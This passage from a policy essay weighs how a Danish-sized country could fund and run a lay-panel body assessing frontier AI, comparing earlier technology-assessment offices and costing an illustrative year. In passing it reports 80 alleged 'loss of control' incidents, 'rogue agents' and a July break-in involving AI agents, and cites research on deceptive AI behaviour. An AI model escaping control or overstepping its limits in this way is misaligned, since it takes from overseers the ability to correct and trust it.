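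The United States has the most power over developers, but its federal government currently shows little interest in using it. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reports, and the accord he presented to them in September is voluntary. California is more active. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lay panel reporting to California's legislature would therefore be much closer to a decision about frontier developers than any panel in Europe. It would also avoid the mistake of the 1997 Boston conference, which had no official body to report to.

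Countries could share the expensive part of the work. The two Danish members who studied the Foundation's future noted in Folketinget's 2014 report that membership of EPTA let a country do politically relevant work fairly cheaply by building on other offices' projects. Several offices could jointly commission one technical report on frontier AI, translate it and give it to their own lay panels. Each panel would address its own parliament, which understands the country's schools, hospitals and politics.

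### Money

Five ways of paying for an AI body are worth testing against what happened to earlier offices:

| Source of money | Record | Main weakness for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | Norway's office has lasted; the Danish Board and OTA closed | One budget negotiation can end it |
| Multi-year grant | TA-SWISS has lasted under multi-year agreements | Parliament can usually still change the yearly amount |
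| Industry levy | No known case among these offices | The companies that pay gain from its closure |
| Tender | Germany's office has lasted | A small country may have only one serious bidder |
| Academic host | Four offices have lasted and none has closed | The host may depend on AI companies |

A four-year grant might have saved the Danish Board in 2011, because cutting about DKK 10 million would probably not have been worth breaking an agreement. A similar grant would have helped OTA less, because the new Republican majority was set on cutting Congress's own spending and the grant might only have postponed the closure.

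A levy would have protected the Danish Board in a different way, because closing a body that the companies concerned must pay for by law frees no money for other purposes. But a levy gives large companies a reason to lobby against the body, and Denmark alone could hardly collect one from developers in California. The EU could, as it already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under its Digital Services Act.

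A levy also differs from how outside evaluation works now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem with evaluators "as always, is money". METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries some experts. A law could set the charge and let a public body choose the assessors, so that a company could not replace them if it disliked their report.

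The objection that a tender in a small country attracts only one serious bidder may be weaker for AI, because a university could bid for the technical work and Democracy X for the citizen panels. But a future government could then cancel either contract, and the citizens would get less from the experts if the two contractors did not work closely together.

An academic host has the best record, but it would have to be chosen carefully, because many computer science departments want research money, computing power or jobs for their graduates from the companies they would be assessing. A national academy of sciences has a wider membership and less to gain from any one industry. Denmark's new research centre on AI in society is another candidate, though its present funding ends in 2027.

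In 2014 the two Danish members favoured a three-party agreement backed by contracts with several ministries. According to their memorandum, the same arrangement had once worked well outside technology assessment, for the foundation Danish Standards, whose work also concerned several ministries. Under this arrangement, no single ministry could have ended the whole programme. Such an agreement, with an academy as host, would probably have survived the negotiations of 2011, though nothing protects a body from a parliament determined to close it.

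### Who would defend it?

Horst suggested that the Board's success in becoming an institution may have left it without active public support. An AI body might start with more goodwill, since rogue agents and lost jobs worry people more than most of the Board's subjects did. But people can worry about AI without caring about the body that assesses it. Many Danes had heard of the consensus conferences, yet few seem to have spoken up when the Board needed their support.

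The body's most reliable defenders would probably be the people who use its work, as members of parliament do in Britain and Norway. Municipal officials, head teachers and hospital managers now have to decide which AI systems to buy, often without anyone independent to ask. If the body answered some of their questions, they would have a practical reason to oppose its closure. Trade unions and consumer organisations also have reasons to want independent advice on AI, and could nominate some of the governors, as the unions did in Denmark.

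A permanent body assessing frontier AI would also have stronger opponents than the Board had. Developers may dislike public questions about matters they want to keep secret, and governments that hope to save money with AI, as Denmark's does, may see lay panels as a delay. Giving every political party a formal role, as Germany does, would help, because a government that wanted to ignore the body would have to overrule its own party members.

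A law that has to be renewed might also help. The Board survived a 1988 proposal to abolish it while it was under a temporary law, and closed after its law had become permanent. One office's history can't show that temporary laws are safer, and the cases also differed because the parties in 1988 were not looking for research money. But a law that required an outside evaluation and a vote every four years would give supporters an occasion to organise and some evidence to use, which the Board's supporters lacked in 2011.

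### Permanent body, expert institute or occasional assembly

Sclove makes the best case for permanent assessment. He argues that without it, a society notices a technology's social effects only after people have built their lives around it, as Americans did with the car, and then has to catch up at great expense. Politicians without their own assessors must also rely on information from the industry concerned. He adds that experts inform the lay panel, and the panel finds questions the experts had missed.

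Sclove also thinks assessment pays for itself. A typical OTA study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, and OTA documented one that helped the government save more than $500 million. That is a strong argument for expert studies, though OTA chose which successes to document, and it had no lay panels, so its record doesn't show whether they would save money too. Sclove does not insist on a government body, since he thought the independent network he proposed could come first, with a congressional office later or alongside it.

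Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, makes the case for experts in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outsiders who test only the finished model come too late, because a model may cause serious harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion, since it became one of OpenAI's assessors seven weeks later, but the July break-in supports its point because no lay panel would have noticed the agents involved.

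Experts still can't settle how much risk other people should accept. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR is well placed to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a nurse or an electrician can reasonably disagree with an engineer about where the threshold should be and what a company owes the public once its models may have crossed it.

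Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. It explains that the company uses evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything. That is a good reason to have evaluators, but it leaves open who questions their conclusions on the public's behalf. A lay panel could do some of this questioning.

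The main arguments for occasional assemblies are cost and flexibility. Morten Østergaard, the minister who closed the Danish Board, argued in 2012 that parliament could order and pay for specific tasks from the Foundation when it needed them. Politicians are more likely to read advice they have asked for, and nobody has to pay for an office between requests. Horst's account gives this view some support, though she does not draw the conclusion herself, because an assembly that has to win backing each time cannot take its supporters for granted. Guston's study of the Boston panel suggests another advantage, which is that journalists take notice of something new.

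Denmark tried Østergaard's approach, but it failed because parliament had set no money aside for it. An occasional system could work better with reserved funding and a rule that let, say, a fifth of members call an assembly. Each assembly would still begin with several months of recruiting staff, panellists and experts. That delay matters more for frontier AI than it did for fisheries or road pricing, so permanent staff with occasional panels would be a sensible compromise.

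### An illustrative year

The following programme illustrates what a country of Denmark's size could set up, and the prices are rough assumptions. An academy of sciences hosts the body under a four-year agreement. It has ten staff: a director, three technical analysts, three project managers for the panels, a parliamentary liaison officer, a press officer and an administrator.

Two panels of 16 consider the same question separately. If they reach similar conclusions, politicians can be more confident that the advice does not depend on a few forceful members or one facilitator. Each panel picks half the experts, and both question all of them at a joint hearing. Each panel then writes its own document, reporting how many members disagreed with each recommendation. In the first year, the question could be what a developer must disclose before a Danish public authority uses its most capable model.

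| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | A cross-party group of members and the public propose questions; the governors choose one; staff invite 4,000 people |
| February to April | Staff select the panels and prepare a background report; last year's panels meet for a weekend to review their advice |
| May | First preparatory weekend |
| June | Second weekend, with final questions and choice of experts |
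| July and August | Staff put the questions to developers, evaluators and the Commission, and publish answers and refusals |
| September | Four-day hearing and the panels' documents |
| October | Presentation to the Folketing as its new session opens, followed by local debates |
| December | The responsible committee replies to each recommendation in writing |

Staff also send members a four-page briefing whenever a new model or incident raises a question for Danish policy. The lead on Epoch AI's index might change about five times between January and September. The briefings cover those changes so the panels can keep to their question.

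| Item | Calculation | DKK |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 10 × 800,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Offices and computers | 10 × 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Panellists' daily payments | 32 people × 8 days × 1,000 | 256,000 |
| Their travel, rooms and meals | 32 people × 8 days × 2,000 | 512,000 |
| Facilitators and meeting rooms | 2 × 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Invitations | 4,000 × 20 | 80,000 |
| Joint hearing | 15 experts × 10,000, plus 300,000 for the hall and streaming | 450,000 |
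| Review weekend | 32 people × 2 days × 3,000, plus 150,000 for rooms and facilitators | 342,000 |
| Outside studies | 2 × 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Computing and access to models | Lump sum | 500,000 |
| Local debates and publications | 20 × 20,000, plus 260,000 | 660,000 |
| Savings for an evaluation every four years | 1,200,000 ÷ 4 | 300,000 |
| **Total** | | **13,800,000** |

That is about €1.85 million, or 31 per cent more than the Board's last full grant, before adjusting for inflation. The lay panels' direct costs are DKK 2.14 million, less than a sixth of the total. Including the three project managers and their offices, the panels cost DKK 4.84 million, or 35 per cent. A government that dropped the panels would therefore still pay for about two-thirds of the programme.

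The analysts' pay is the least certain figure, because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them. If each of the three analysts cost twice as much, the total would rise to DKK 16.2 million. Working 44 weeks a year, they would have time for nearly five studies the size of METR's study of Anthropic. That study took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

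They would not have METR's access, though, and the budget can't buy it. If the developers didn't answer the summer's questions, the panels would spend September deciding what a public authority should do about a product whose maker won't show its evidence. A Danish ministry can at least refuse to buy the product.
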